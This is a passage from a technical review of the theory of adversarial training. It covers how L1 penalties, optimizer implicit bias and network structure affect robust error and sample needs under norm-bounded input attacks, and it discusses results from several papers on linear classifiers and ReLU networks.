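Their main theorems concern L2 attacks and gradient descent that starts from zero weights. When d/n grows without limit, training ends close to the vector with the smallest L2 norm that fits the data. Its L2 norm shrinks like √(n/d), so an L2 attack of fixed size adds almost nothing to the training loss. The robust training loss goes to zero, while the robust error on new data approaches the error of always predicting zero. Their simulation with 20 examples, 1,000 coordinates and 10 useful ones showed the same pattern. They prove that adding an L1 penalty of order at least √(s log d/n) makes the robust error approach its minimum, provided that the teacher is sparse, the inputs are uncorrelated and the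 attack is not too strong.

Under an L2 attack, the loss contains ‖β‖₂ instead of ‖β‖₁, so it does not favour zero weights. Xing and colleagues also consider sup-norm attacks, for which the failure occurs when ε is at most of order 1/√d. The L1 norm of the fitted vector is at most √d times its L2 norm, so the attack term still goes to zero at this radius.

| Result | Attack | Training radius | Error measured |
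|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and Huo: near-optimal rate | Sup norm | about √(log d/n) | Unattacked, on training inputs |
| Xing and colleagues: failure | L2 | fixed | Robust, on new inputs |
| Xing and colleagues: failure | Sup norm | at most about 1/√d | Robust, on new inputs |

The two sup-norm results are compatible because they concern different radii, 1/√d and √(log d/n). At d = 10,000 and n = 1,000, these are 0.01 and 0.096. Sup-norm adversarial training can replace the lasso penalty at the larger radius, but at the smaller one it fits the noise, so a separate penalty can still help. Xing and colleagues also report gains from adding the penalty when training image classifiers.

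### Neural networks: sparse gradients

The effect of a small attack on a neural network depends on the input gradient, the vector of rates at which the output changes with each input coordinate. A sup-norm attack of small radius ε can move the output by about ε times the gradient's L1 norm. Researchers have noticed that adversarially trained image classifiers have gradients concentrated on few pixels, which makes their saliency maps (pictures of the pixels that most affect a prediction) cleaner.

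Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) give a proof for two-layer networks in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*. The networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, and classify inputs into two classes. The proof covers a variant of adversarial training that adds two terms to the ordinary loss. The first is the furthest that an attack can push each output towards the wrong label, and the second is weight decay, a penalty on the squared weights. This variant matches standard adversarial training only for certain losses.

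In the theorem, the sample and the network's width grow while ε and the weight decay shrink at the same rate, for example as n^(−1/3). Some subsequence of the trained networks then converges to a classifier with the lowest possible expected loss. Among all such classifiers, the limit minimizes the average L1 norm of the input gradient plus a measure of the function's complexity. For a linear classifier, the gradient is the weight vector w, so this sum is ‖w‖₁ plus a multiple of ‖w‖₂. For attacks in another norm, the dual norm replaces the L1 norm.

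This selection has an effect only if several classifiers tie for the lowest expected loss. The theorem assumes that data can occur anywhere in the input region. Under that assumption, the common cross-entropy loss has at most one minimizer, so in the limit there are no ties for the L1 term to break. Ties can occur with the absolute-error loss. The theorem also doesn't give the number of examples needed to reach a given robust error.

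In experiments on deeper networks, Lunk and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 and examined existing ResNet-50 models for ImageNet, a large photo dataset. Training with a larger sup-norm radius gave gradients with smaller L1 norms and more entries near zero. The gradients were also sparser on a measure that compares their L1 and L2 norms and so ignores their overall size. Neither L2 adversarial training nor stronger weight decay increased sparsity on that measure.

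Sparse gradients do not imply sparse weights. For example, a network with two ReLU units that outputs max{0, x₁ + x₂} + max{0, x₁ − x₂} has no zero weights, but its gradient is (2, 0) wherever both units are active. Sparse weights can also produce a dense gradient. A network that sums max{0, xⱼ} over all d coordinates uses one input weight per unit, but when every coordinate is positive, its gradient has no zeros and an L1 norm of d.

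## How much does an L1 penalty help at a given sample size?

An L1 penalty reduces robust error most when examples are scarce and the attack is strong. But if the teacher weights are dense, every linear classifier does little better than guessing under those conditions. The main evidence comes from the April 2026 version of the paper by Vilucchio and colleagues, which calculates the exact robust error for several penalties as n and d grow at a fixed ratio. The L1 theorem doesn't give these errors because it only bounds the complexity of a class of classifiers.

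### A model with an exact answer

Each input coordinate in the model is an independent Gaussian variable with mean 0 and variance 1. The label is the sign of w\*·x, where w\* is the vector of teacher weights. The theory also allows noisy labels, but the comparisons below use noiseless ones. The learner trains a linear classifier adversarially with the logistic loss and adds the penalty

λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|^r.

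The penalty is L1 when r = 1, squared L2 when r = 2, and L3 when r = 3. In the main comparisons, Vilucchio and colleagues tune λ separately for each penalty, so none performs worse because of a badly chosen strength.

They split robust error into ordinary error and *boundary error*, the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that an attack can make it get wrong. In the limit, both depend on only three summary statistics of the learned weights:

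- w·w\*/d, the overlap with the teacher;
- ‖w‖₂²/d, the squared L2 norm per coordinate;
- ‖w‖₁/d, the L1 norm per coordinate.

A theorem by Gordon lets us replace the n × d matrix of random training inputs with two random vectors. A computer can then find the three statistics by solving a small system of equations iteratively, without training a classifier.

The overlap and the L2 norm determine the angle between w and w\*, and the ordinary error is this angle divided by 180°. At 90° the classifier gets half of inputs wrong, no better than chance, and at 60° it gets a third wrong.

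The boundary error also depends on the L1 norm. Across inputs, the score w·x has a standard deviation of ‖w‖₂, and the attack can move it by ε‖w‖₁. The strength of the attack relative to the scores is therefore

ε‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ = ε√d × spread, where spread = ‖w‖₁/(√d ‖w‖₂).

The spread is 1 when all the weights have the same size, about 0.80 when they follow a Gaussian distribution, and 1/√d when only one is nonzero. An L1 penalty can lower robust error by reducing the spread, provided it doesn't turn w too far from the teacher.

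### The attack radius and the teacher

If ε stayed fixed as d grew, an attacker could eventually flip almost every prediction of a classifier with dense weights. In the model, ε therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. The two versions of the paper print this assumption differently, but the error formulas require the 1/√d scaling, and Vilucchio and colleagues derive it in an appendix to the 2024 version. The ε values in their plots are values of ε√d, which this report calls the scaled radius. At d = 1,000, a scaled radius of 0.2 allows each coordinate to change by at most 0.0063.

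Even so, the attack is strong enough that the teacher itself is not fully robust, because many Gaussian inputs lie close to its boundary. If the teacher's weights are Gaussian, the formulas give a robust error of 13% at a scaled radius of 0.2 and 37% at 0.6. The bounds of Tsilivis and colleagues do not apply here, because they assume a teacher that no attack can fool.

The theory covers any teacher whose weights are drawn independently from one fixed distribution with finite variance. Vilucchio and colleagues give formulas for Gaussian weights and for sparse weights equal to 0, 1 or −1, but they don't say which distribution they used for their plots. They expect the L2 penalty to be the most accurate without an attack, which suggests that the plots use dense Gaussian weights. Even their sparse teacher has a fixed share of nonzero weights, so the number of useful coordinates grows with d.

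### Where L1 beats L2

The main comparison uses a scaled radius of 0.2 and values of n/d from about 0.01 to 1. Simulations with d = 1,000 and ten random data sets accompany the theoretical curves. When n/d is small, the L1 penalty gives a lower robust error than the L2 and L3 penalties. As n/d shrinks, the boundary error falls towards zero only with the L1 penalty.

A second plot shows the difference between L2 and L1 for scaled radii up to 0.5. The difference ranges from about 4 percentage points in favour of L2 to about 10 in favour of L1, and L1 does better where the radius is large and n/d is small.

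Vilucchio and colleagues vary the penalty's exponent r continuously at n/d = 1, for scaled radii from 0.01 to 0.6. The best exponent moves smoothly from 2 towards 1 as the radius grows, so at intermediate radii a value such as 1.5 can beat both L1 and L2. The robust errors in their plot lie between roughly 25% and 45%.

The best exponent depends on the norm that limits the attack, so a smaller exponent is not always better. As the attack grows, the best exponent approaches 2 for attacks limited in L2 norm and 3 for attacks limited in L3/2 norm. These are the exponents of the dual norms, which agrees with the rule that Awasthi and colleagues derived from their bounds.

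### Why the largest gains come near chance

When the angle to the teacher is close to 90° and the scaled radius is small, the error formulas reduce to

robust error ≈ 1/2 − c/π + 0.4 × ε√d × spread,

where c is the cosine of the angle. A classifier that has learned almost nothing has c near 0. If its weights are also spread out, its robust error exceeds 1/2, because the attacker can flip some of the answers that were right by luck. With Gaussian weights and a scaled radius of 0.2, c must exceed about 0.2 before the classifier does better than giving every input the same label.

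Vilucchio and colleagues fitted power laws to their solutions for small n/d, using a scaled radius of 0.3 and a fixed λ of 0.001:

| Penalty | Cosine with the teacher | Spread of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | (n/d)^0.91 | (n/d)^0.51 |
| L2 | (n/d)^0.50 | about constant |
| L3 | (n/d)^0.50 | about constant |

If n/d falls by a factor of 100, the cosine between the classifier and the teacher falls by a factor of 10 under L2 but by about 66 under L1. The L1 classifier can still have the lower robust error because its weights become more concentrated, which reduces the effect of the attack. The exponents behind these factors come from numerical fits, so this explanation of the vanishing boundary error is not a proof.

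At n/d = 0.1, with tuned λ and scaled radii from 0.1 to 0.3, the robust errors for all the exponents lie between about 46% and 52%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a robust error of 50%.

### How many examples does L1 save?

Vilucchio and colleagues compare errors at equal n/d and don't report how many examples an L1 penalty saves at equal error. A simplified calculation gives an idea of that saving. It uses their error formulas for large d but replaces their learners with two rules that have simple solutions.

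The first rule stands in for training with an L2 penalty. A strong L2 penalty keeps the weights small, which makes the logistic loss nearly linear. Adversarial training then returns, up to scale, the average of yᵢxᵢ with every entry shrunk towards zero by ε. Dan and colleagues use the same rule for Gaussian classes, but here ε is too small to remove much noise. The noise in each entry has a standard deviation of about 1/√n, and at n/d = 0.1 and a scaled radius of 0.2, ε is only 6% of that.

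The second rule, which stands in for the L1 penalty, shrinks every entry of the average by a larger amount, chosen to minimize the robust error. At n/d = 0.1, the best amount is about one standard deviation of the entries, which sets roughly 70% of the weights to zero.

For a Gaussian teacher and a scaled radius of 0.2, the results are:

| n/d | Robust error, L2-type rule | Robust error, L1-type rule | Examples L2 needs to match L1 |
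|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 53.8% | 50.0% | 6 times as many |
| 0.1 | 48.4% | 47.0% | 1.4 times as many |
| 1 | 34.8% | 34.7% | 1.02 times as many |

The sixfold reduction in samples in the first row is not useful in practice, because a classifier that always gives the same answer does just as well. The reduction almost disappears as the classifiers become useful. A stronger attack widens the difference in error but doesn't make the result more useful. At a scaled radius of 0.5 and n/d = 0.1, the robust errors are 57% and 50%.

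The saving is much larger if the teacher is sparse. Suppose only 1% of its weights are nonzero, and these all have the same size. At n/d = 0.1 and a scaled radius of 0.2, the L2-type rule has a robust error of 48%, compared with 35% for the L1-type rule. The L2-type rule would need about seven times as many examples to reach 35%, or about 700 instead of 100 at d = 1,000.

These are estimates for simplified rules with the best possible amount of shrinkage, so a full L1-penalized classifier could reduce the required sample size by a different amount. The pattern agrees with the earlier results for Gaussian classes with sparse means, where many fewer examples were needed when useless weights were set to zero. With a dense teacher, the small weights that an L1 penalty removes also contain signal, so removing them improves robustness but lowers accuracy.

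### A check on real images

Vilucchio and colleagues also trained linear classifiers to distinguish MNIST 0s from 1s, using between about 80 and 800 training images. They report that the L1 penalty gave the lowest robust error, in agreement with the Gaussian theory.

The radii in this test are 1.0 and 2.0, with pixel values between 0 and 1. These must be scaled radii too, since an unscaled radius of 1 would let the attacker turn any image into any other. Dividing by √784 = 28 gives changes of about 0.036 and 0.071 per pixel.

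The classifiers all have errors between about 0.2% and 1.2%, which is only 2 to 12 of the 1,000 test images. For a true error of 0.5%, random variation in the test set alone gives a standard deviation of about 0.2 percentage points. Small differences between penalties could therefore be due to chance, although using the same test images for every penalty makes the comparison somewhat more reliable.

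The test also uses λ = 0.001 for every penalty. The same λ affects a sum of absolute weights differently than a sum of squares, so the L1 penalty may have performed better partly because this value suited it better. The test supports the theory for one easy pair of digits, but comparing tuned penalties on a harder task would be more informative.

### Yin and colleagues' earlier experiments

In 2019, Yin and colleagues tested how L1 penalties affect the robust generalization gap. They adversarially trained linear classifiers on all ten MNIST digits, using only 1,000 training images to make the gap easier to see. For each attack radius and penalty strength λ, they trained ten classifiers, each on a new random sample. The gap narrowed as λ increased.

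Yin and colleagues plot only the gap between the robust error on training images and on new ones. A penalty can also narrow this gap by worsening the fit to the training data. For example, a λ large enough to make every weight zero nearly closes the gap but leaves a robust error of about 90%. Their results therefore don't show which λ, if any, reduced the robust error on new images.

The image-resizing experiment described earlier used no penalty, and the gap widened as the images grew from 196 to 784 to 3,136 pixels. Enlarging the images halved the pixel values but left the attack radius the same, and for a linear classifier this explains the whole effect of enlarging them. The enlarged problem would be equivalent to the original if the radius were also halved, or if each pixel were copied at full brightness and the radius left unchanged.

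The experiment still fairly illustrates the theorem, which also fixes ε and can fix the inputs' L2 norms as d grows. But higher-resolution photographs don't normally have darker pixels, so the result doesn't imply that higher resolution by itself makes robust learning harder.

Each pixel in the 196-pixel images is the square root of the sum of the squares of four old ones, so four pixels of value 0.5 become a single pixel of value 1. This makes the attack relatively weaker, but it also removes detail from the image.

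Yin and colleagues also trained a network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers on the whole MNIST training set, with an L1 penalty on the weights. They used repeated gradient steps to find attacks, both for adversarial training and to measure the gap. The gap again narrowed as λ grew. The plot has the same limitation as the one for linear classifiers, and a gradient search may miss the worst allowed change to an image. Each of the two penalty experiments uses only one training-set size, so neither measures how much an L1 penalty reduces the number of examples needed.

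## Can the training algorithm supply or undo the benefit?

The training algorithm can supply or undo the benefit when many classifiers fit the training data perfectly even under attack, which is usual when there are more coordinates than examples. The loss alone then doesn't determine which of these classifiers training returns. Algorithms tend towards particular solutions, often the one with the smallest value of some norm, and researchers call this tendency *implicit bias*. This bias can have much the same effect as adding an L1 or L2 penalty to the loss.

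### Two coordinates, two solutions

Suppose that the training set is a single example, x = (2, 1) with label +1, and that its worst-case score must be at least 1. The table gives the weights with the smallest L2 norm, those with the smallest L1 norm, and the largest attack radius that each classifier tolerates on this example.

| Attack radius in training | Smallest L2 norm | Radius tolerated | Smallest L1 norm | Radius tolerated |
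|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.4, 0.2) | 1.67 | (0.5, 0) | 2 |
| 0.5 | (0.6, 0.2) | 1.75 | (0.67, 0) | 2 |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | (1, 0) | 2 |

The L2 solution shrinks each coordinate towards zero by ε, then weights it in proportion to what remains. Dan and colleagues found the same rule for Gaussian classes. The L1 solution puts all its weight on the larger coordinate. At ε = 1 the attack can cancel the smaller coordinate, so the two solutions coincide.

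### Which norm each algorithm minimizes

*Steepest descent* is a family of algorithms that differ in how they measure the length of a step. Each algorithm takes the step of a given length that reduces the loss fastest. Measuring length in the L2 norm gives ordinary gradient descent. Under the L1 norm, the best step changes only the coordinate with the largest gradient, which gives coordinate descent. Under the sup norm, the best step moves every coordinate by the same amount, which gives sign descent.

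Tsilivis and colleagues proved which solution these algorithms reach in adversarial training of a linear classifier. They assume that some linear classifier withstands the attack on every training example, that the loss is exponential (the sum of exp(−worst-case score) over the examples), and that the steps are infinitesimally small. Steepest descent in the Lr norm then converges, in direction, to a solution of

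minimize ‖w‖ᵣ subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ) − ε‖w‖₁ ≥ 1 for every i.

Gradient descent therefore finds the robust separator with the smallest L2 norm, and coordinate descent finds one with the smallest L1 norm.

The proof compares the training path with the best possible direction. Let γ be the largest worst-case score that a vector of r-norm 1 can achieve on every training example. Moving along that vector raises every worst-case score by at least γ per unit of length. Steepest descent reduces the loss at least as fast, so log(1/loss) also rises by at least γ per unit of length. Every example's worst-case score is at least log(1/loss), and the path is at least as long as the distance from the starting point to the current weights w. Every worst-case score is therefore at least γ‖w‖ᵣ, apart from a constant that stops mattering as the weights grow, and γ is the best possible ratio of score to norm.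 The argument works only if the same norm measures the steps and the final weights, which is why each algorithm minimizes its own norm.

A larger attack brings the gradient descent solution closer to the L1 solution. Li, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, showed that this solution also minimizes ‖w‖₂ + λ‖w‖₁, where λ grows with ε, among the weights that fit the unattacked examples with a score of at least 1.

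With coordinate descent, ordinary and adversarial training favour the same classifiers, as the L1 columns of the table show. The worst-case score per unit of L1 norm is y(w·x)/‖w‖₁ − ε, so the attack subtracts the same ε for every classifier and does not change which one is best.

If ε is so large that no linear classifier can classify every training example correctly under attack, the loss has a finite minimum. Li and colleagues proved that minimizing it is equivalent to ordinary training with an explicit L1 penalty. Any algorithm that reaches the minimum gets the same benefit, so implicit bias matters only when the training set is separable under attack.

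### The same functions with different parameters

Changing how a model represents its weights can also change the solution. A *diagonal linear network* computes w·x like any linear classifier, but builds each weight from two parameters:

wⱼ = aⱼ² − bⱼ².

It can represent the same classifiers, but gradient descent now acts on a and b, and it tends towards solutions where those parameters have a small L2 norm. For a weight of 4, the sum of squares is smallest when a = 2 and b = 0, where it equals 4. Across all the weights, the smallest possible sum of squares is Σⱼ |wⱼ|, the L1 norm of the weights.

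The example x = (2, 1) shows how this happens during training. Without an attack, each weight aⱼ² grows at a rate proportional to its current size times xⱼ. If both weights start at one millionth, the second is about 0.001 when the first reaches 1. In an ordinary linear model trained by gradient descent from zero, the second weight would be 0.5 when the first reaches 1.

Tsilivis and colleagues proved that the L1 problem and the problem for a and b have equivalent solutions under attack. Their convergence result is weaker, showing only that if the training loss goes to zero, the parameters converge in direction to a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum. They expect that point to be the global minimum but do not prove it.

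### Learning curves with and without an attack

These results predict that gradient descent on a linear model will do badly in whichever of the four combinations of sparse and dense data the bound favours L1. Tsilivis and colleagues tested this with d = 512 and between 64 and 1,024 training examples. Dense vectors had Gaussian entries, and sparse ones had about four nonzero entries, each +1 or −1. They compared gradient descent, coordinate descent and gradient descent on a diagonal network, using about 262,000 test inputs.

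For each training set, they found the largest radius ε\* at which a linear classifier could still fit the set robustly, then trained and tested at ε = ε\*/4. Nearly all the runs reached 100% robust accuracy on the training data, so the robust generalization gap is almost the same as the robust error on new inputs.

| Teacher weights | Inputs | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | Dense | L1 better, with or without an attack | As predicted, with a larger lead under attack |
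| Dense | Sparse | L2 better, with or without an attack | Coordinate descent had no advantage |
| Dense | Dense | L2 slightly better without an attack, similar with one | Similar without an attack, L1 far better with one |
| Sparse | Sparse | Similar without an attack, L1 better with one | Unclear |

The dense–dense prediction failed. With few examples, the algorithms' robust gaps differed by more than 20 percentage points, in favour of coordinate descent and the diagonal network.

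That difference is less useful than it looks. An estimate based on Gordon's theorem, which Vilucchio and colleagues used for explicit penalties, puts the attack radius at about 0.06 for 64 examples. At this radius, the dense teacher itself has a robust error of around 70%. Coordinate descent has a robust error of roughly 60% and gradient descent has a higher one, so both do worse than always giving the same answer. For a sparse teacher with dense inputs, the same kind of estimate puts the teacher's robust error at only about 10%, so L1's advantage can be useful there.

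The sparse–sparse result is unclear because the paper's appendix specifies Gaussian inputs, which are dense, for that case. Averaged over sample sizes, coordinate descent's lead generally grew as the radius rose from zero to ε\*/4. The lead should disappear at ε\*, where all the algorithms have the same solutions.

A smaller robust error could also come with a larger error on unattacked inputs. With a dense teacher, dense inputs and training at ε\*/2, gradient descent was more accurate than coordinate descent on unattacked inputs.

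At each sample size, the attack is the same for all the algorithms, so their errors are comparable. But adding training examples can lower ε\* but never raise it, so the attack tends to weaken as the sample size grows. The curves therefore don't show how many examples an algorithm needs to reach a given robust error at a fixed radius.

### Image classifiers

Tsilivis and colleagues also trained neural networks on MNIST, but compared gradient descent with sign descent because coordinate descent was too slow and hard to run. In a linear model, sign descent keeps the size of the largest weight small. Of the three norms, this is the worst one to keep small for resisting sup-norm attacks, so the linear theory would favour gradient descent.

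The results went both ways:

- **Networks with one hidden layer, trained on 2s and 7s.** Without an attack, the two algorithms performed about equally. At ε = 0.2, sign descent had about 4 points higher robust test accuracy, averaged over three runs, although both algorithms fitted the training images perfectly under attack. It also avoided the late drop in robustness that gradient descent showed.
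- **Convolutional networks, trained on all ten digits.** Gradient descent did better, and its lead was larger with fewer images and stronger attacks.

Both experiments suggest that the choice of algorithm matters more under attack. Neither tests whether an L1 bias helps, and the reversal shows that we can't assume the ranking from linear models holds for networks.

Part of the difficulty is that a network's parameters are not the weights on its input. *Flavors of Margin* (Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory of steepest descent to deep networks in which scaling all the parameters by a factor scales the output by a power of that factor. Once such a network fits the training data, training tends towards solutions that satisfy the first-order conditions for minimising the parameter norm that defines the algorithm. The theorem covers ordinary training, and a small parameter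 norm does not by itself rule out the large L1 norm of the input gradient that a sup-norm attack exploits.

The same question applies to newer optimizers. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared SGD, AdamW and Muon on CIFAR-10, using a PreActResNet-18 network and sup-norm attacks of radius 8/255. SGD is gradient descent on small batches of examples, AdamW is related to sign descent, and Muon replaces each update matrix with a nearly orthogonal one.

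| Optimizer | Ordinary accuracy, best checkpoint | Robust accuracy, best checkpoint | Robust accuracy, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 78.6% | 45.8% | 41.7% |
| Muon | 78.0% | 43.9% | 43.7% |
| AdamW | 65.2% | 39.6% | 38.6% |

AdamW's classifier was also much less accurate without an attack, so its lower robustness may reflect poor training in general. Whether SGD or Muon gives the more robust classifier depends on when training stops. The experiment used only one training-set size and did not measure the L1 norm, so it provides little evidence about sparsity. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) lists how these optimizers' biases affect adversarial robustness as an open question.

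### Do large steps change the solution?

The theorem on steepest descent assumes infinitesimal steps, but real training uses finite steps, often large ones. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, removed this assumption for gradient descent on a linear classifier with the logistic loss. An earlier proof by Li and colleagues needed steps exponentially small in √d. Feng and Paudice showed that if the training set is separable under attack, any constant step size leads to the same robust separator with the smallest L2 norm, so larger steps don't replace gradient descent's L2 bias with an L1 bias.

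Convergence is extremely slow. After t steps, the distance between the learned direction and its limit is at most of order log(log t)/log t. Feng and Paudice use two positive examples, (0.5, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.5), with ε = 0.25, to show that this rate is the best possible. In this case, the limit puts all the weight on the first coordinate. During training, the first weight grows like 4 log t and the second like 4 log(log t), so ignoring constants, the second is still about 19% of the first after a million steps and 12% after a trillion. A classifier can keep many nonzero weights long after it fits the data, even when the solution it is approaching is sparse.

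Dimension can also slow training. For any number of steps T that is large enough relative to 1/ε, Feng and Paudice construct a data set on which the loss after T steps is still above a positive level that depends only on ε, whatever the step size. The data set is a single example with one coordinate equal to 2 and 16T⁴ tiny coordinates. The robust solution gives the tiny coordinates zero weight, but gradient descent gives them small weights that keep overshooting zero. The attacker can exploit the sum of these weights' absolute values, so the loss stays high and still rises from time to time, however long training lasts.

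The example is extreme, since even T = 100 requires 1.6 billion coordinates. On any fixed separable data set, the loss still falls roughly as 1/t. The obstacle here is the number of training steps, and collecting more examples would not remove it.

### Fewer examples, or only a smaller gap?

In the simulations, every learner fitted the training data almost perfectly, so an L1 bias from the optimizer can reduce the robust error itself when the teacher is sparse. The bias should also reduce the number of examples needed to reach a given robust error, but the simulations don't measure by how much.

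The saving may be smaller than a well-chosen explicit penalty would give. Stojanovic, Donhauser and Yang (2022), in *Tight bounds for maximum ℓ₁-margin classifiers*, studied the classifier that coordinate descent approaches in ordinary training. The inputs are Gaussian, the labels are noiseless, and the teacher has L2 norm 1 and few nonzero weights. The ordinary error is then of order

(‖w\*‖₁²/n)^(1/3),

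up to logarithmic factors. Reducing the error tenfold takes about 1,000 times as many examples. The best methods for a teacher with s nonzero weights have an error of order s log d/n, so they need only about ten times as many.

The minimum-L1 classifier's error falls slowly because the classifier has to keep every training example well away from its boundary, while the teacher's boundary passes very close to some of them. The classifier's direction shifts to accommodate those few examples. If a constant share of the labels is wrong, the classifier fits those labels too, and Stojanovic and colleagues show that its error falls only as 1/√log(d/n). A penalized classifier can leave some examples misclassified or close to the boundary.

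The noiseless result also implies that the robust error of adversarial training with coordinate descent can't fall faster than the cube-root rate, as long as the training set is separable under attack. In that case the attack doesn't change the classifier that coordinate descent approaches, and robust error is never below ordinary error.

For Gaussian inputs and a fixed attack radius, a large enough training set cannot be fit perfectly under attack, because some examples fall too close to any possible boundary. The attack then acts as an L1 penalty, whichever algorithm minimizes the loss. The optimizer's own bias can therefore reduce the number of examples needed only while the training set is small enough to fit perfectly under attack.

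## Do the dimension-free bounds carry over to neural networks?

The dimension-free bounds carry over only in part. For one-hidden-layer networks with an L1 limit on the first layer, bounding a pessimistic substitute for the robust loss gives an attack term with no powers of d. Compression arguments give a similar result for networks whose weights are nearly sparse. Awasthi and colleagues bound the robust loss directly, as does *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, but their bounds still grow with √d, even under an L1 limit, because they depend on the number of weights in the first layer.

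### Why networks need different proofs

An attack can lower a linear classifier's score by at most ε‖w‖₁, but networks have no formula as simple. Both the best attack and its effect can depend on the input. For example, the small ReLU network max{0, x₁} + max{0, −x₁} computes |x₁|. To lower this score, an attacker decreases x₁ if it is positive and increases it if it is negative. If |x₁| is below ε, the score can fall only by |x₁|. Awasthi and colleagues point out that, for general networks, it is NP-hard even to check whether a given model withstands attacks on a single input.

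Because of this dependence, the usual proofs also fail under attack. Without an attack, theorists bound a network's complexity one layer at a time, treating the earlier layers' outputs on the training examples as fixed inputs to the next layer. *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* explains that this no longer works because the worst input for the first two layers of a three-layer network is generally not the worst input for the whole network. Adding a layer therefore changes the inputs on which the earlier layers have to be analysed.

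### Networks inherit √d from linear classifiers

A lower bound is easier, because networks can imitate linear classifiers. Yin and colleagues consider ReLU networks in which the product of the layers' spectral norms is at most r. (A matrix's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector's L2 norm.) They prove that the adversarial Rademacher complexity A satisfies

A ≥ c r ( ‖X‖_F/n + ε√(d/n) ),

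where c is a constant and ‖X‖_F is the square root of the sum of squares of all the coordinates of all n inputs.

The proof uses the identity t = max{0, t} − max{0, −t}. The first layer has two units with weights w and −w, and the last layer subtracts the second output from the first, so the network computes w·x. Any layers in between can pass the two values along unchanged, because ReLU units do not alter nonnegative values. The first layer has spectral norm √2‖w‖₂, the last has √2, and the layers in between have 1, so the product is 2‖w‖₂. The class therefore contains every linear classifier with ‖w‖₂ ≤ r/2.

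A class can match random signs at least as well as any class it contains, so the networks' complexity is at least that of these linear classifiers. Putting W = r/2 into the linear lower bound gives an attack term of at least εr√d/(4√(2n)).

In 2017, Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky proved an upper bound for ordinary learning that depends on the layer widths only logarithmically. They also limit, for each layer, the sum of the L2 norms of its units' incoming weights. The linear construction still fits in their class if this limit is at least twice the spectral limit, so the extra limit does not explain why √d appears only under attack.

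The lower bound concerns true worst-case scores. It describes a whole class of networks, so it can't be used to calculate an error guarantee for a particular trained network. As with linear classifiers, its √d factor comes from weights spread evenly over the input. An L1 limit on the first layer excludes such weights unless the limit grows with √d.

### Substitute losses

Yin and colleagues get an upper bound under such a limit by replacing the robust loss of a one-hidden-layer ReLU network with a larger loss that a computer can calculate. Their method comes from a 2018 paper by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang.

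As the attacker moves the input from x to x′, the score changes at a rate that depends on which hidden units are active. The drop is therefore at most ε times the fastest rate that any combination of active units and attack signs could produce. Finding the worst combination is a hard combinatorial problem because it involves products of variables that take only two values. The method replaces the table of these products with any symmetric matrix that has diagonal entries of at most 1 and is positive semidefinite, meaning that multiplying it on both sides by the same vector never gives a negative number. Many matrices besides these tables qualify, so the new maximum is at least as large as the original, but a computer can find it in polynomial time.

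This maximum does not depend on x. The substitute loss therefore subtracts the same amount from every example's margin, as the attack does in the linear case, and the linear argument works again. The largest subtraction is at most 2εb₁b₂, where b₁ limits the sum of all absolute weights in the first layer and b₂ limits the sum of the L2 norms of the output units' weights. With margin γ, the attack term in the bound is

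2εb₁b₂/(γ√n),

which contains no d and no logarithm.

The ordinary term does contain logarithms. If s₁ and s₂ limit the two layers' spectral norms, it equals

(60 log(n) log(2D)/(γn)) × s₁s₂ [ (b₁/s₁)^(2/3) + (b₂/s₂)^(2/3) ]^(3/2) × ‖X‖_F,

where D is the largest of the input dimension, the number of hidden units and the number of classes. As with linear classifiers, dimension can also return through the data, because ‖X‖_F is a√(dn) when the root-mean-square pixel value is a. The limit b₁ adds up the weights of all the hidden units, so it may have to grow with the width of the network.

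The constants are also very large. For 60,000 MNIST images with a = 0.3, ε = 0.1 and all four limits equal to 1, the ordinary term is about 470/γ and the attack term is 0.0008/γ. No network within these limits can have a margin above about 12 on an image with a typical L2 norm. The bound on the error is therefore at least 40, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Yin and colleagues did not calculate the bound for a trained network.

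The substitute loss can also be much larger than the true robust loss. When a hidden unit is so far from active that no allowed attack can activate it, the unit doesn't help the attacker but still increases the substitute loss.

Khim and Loh use another substitute, the tree transform. It separates the paths from the input to the output and lets the attacker choose a different perturbation for each one. Suppose two hidden units both compute max{0, x₁} and the output subtracts one from the other. The score is always zero, so no real attack can change it. At x₁ = 1 and ε = 0.1, the tree transform lets the attacker lower the first unit to 0.9 and raise the second to 1.1, for a score of −0.2. *Adversarial Risk Bounds for Neural Networks through Sparsity based Compression* (Balda, Behboodi and colleagues, 2019) states that the resulting two-class bound does not depend explicitly on dimension when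 the inputs have bounded L2 norm.

*Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* argues that such results cannot bound the robust generalization gap because they do not bound the complexity of the robust loss itself. This is correct, but the semidefinite and tree substitutes still give valid guarantees. They are never smaller than the true robust loss, so a network with a small substitute loss on new data also has a small robust error. Gao and Wang's 2021 substitute, the loss after a single gradient-based attack step, does not give this guarantee, because another allowed attack may produce a larger loss.

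### Direct bounds for shallow networks

Awasthi and colleagues avoid substitutes and work with the true worst-case scores. They start with a single ReLU unit, for which a formula exists. Under a sup-norm attack, the worst-case score of y max{0, w·x} is

y max{ 0, w·x − εy‖w‖₁ }.

Their upper bound has the same attack term as the bound for linear classifiers. Under the limit ‖w‖ₚ ≤ W, this term is εW d^(1/q)/(2√n), so an L1 limit again removes the power of d. The ordinary term can be smaller than in the linear case because it omits positive examples whose coordinates are all within ε of zero. The attacker can move such an input to zero, where the unit outputs 0 whatever its weights are, so these examples cannot help the class match random signs.

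They also prove a lower bound that depends on the data. Under an L2 limit, suppose that half of the examples have label −1 and that ε√d is large compared with a typical pixel value. Inserting weights of equal size and random signs into their formula then gives a lower bound of about εW√d/(4√n). The choice between an L1 and an L2 limit therefore matters as much for a single ReLU unit as it does for a linear classifier.

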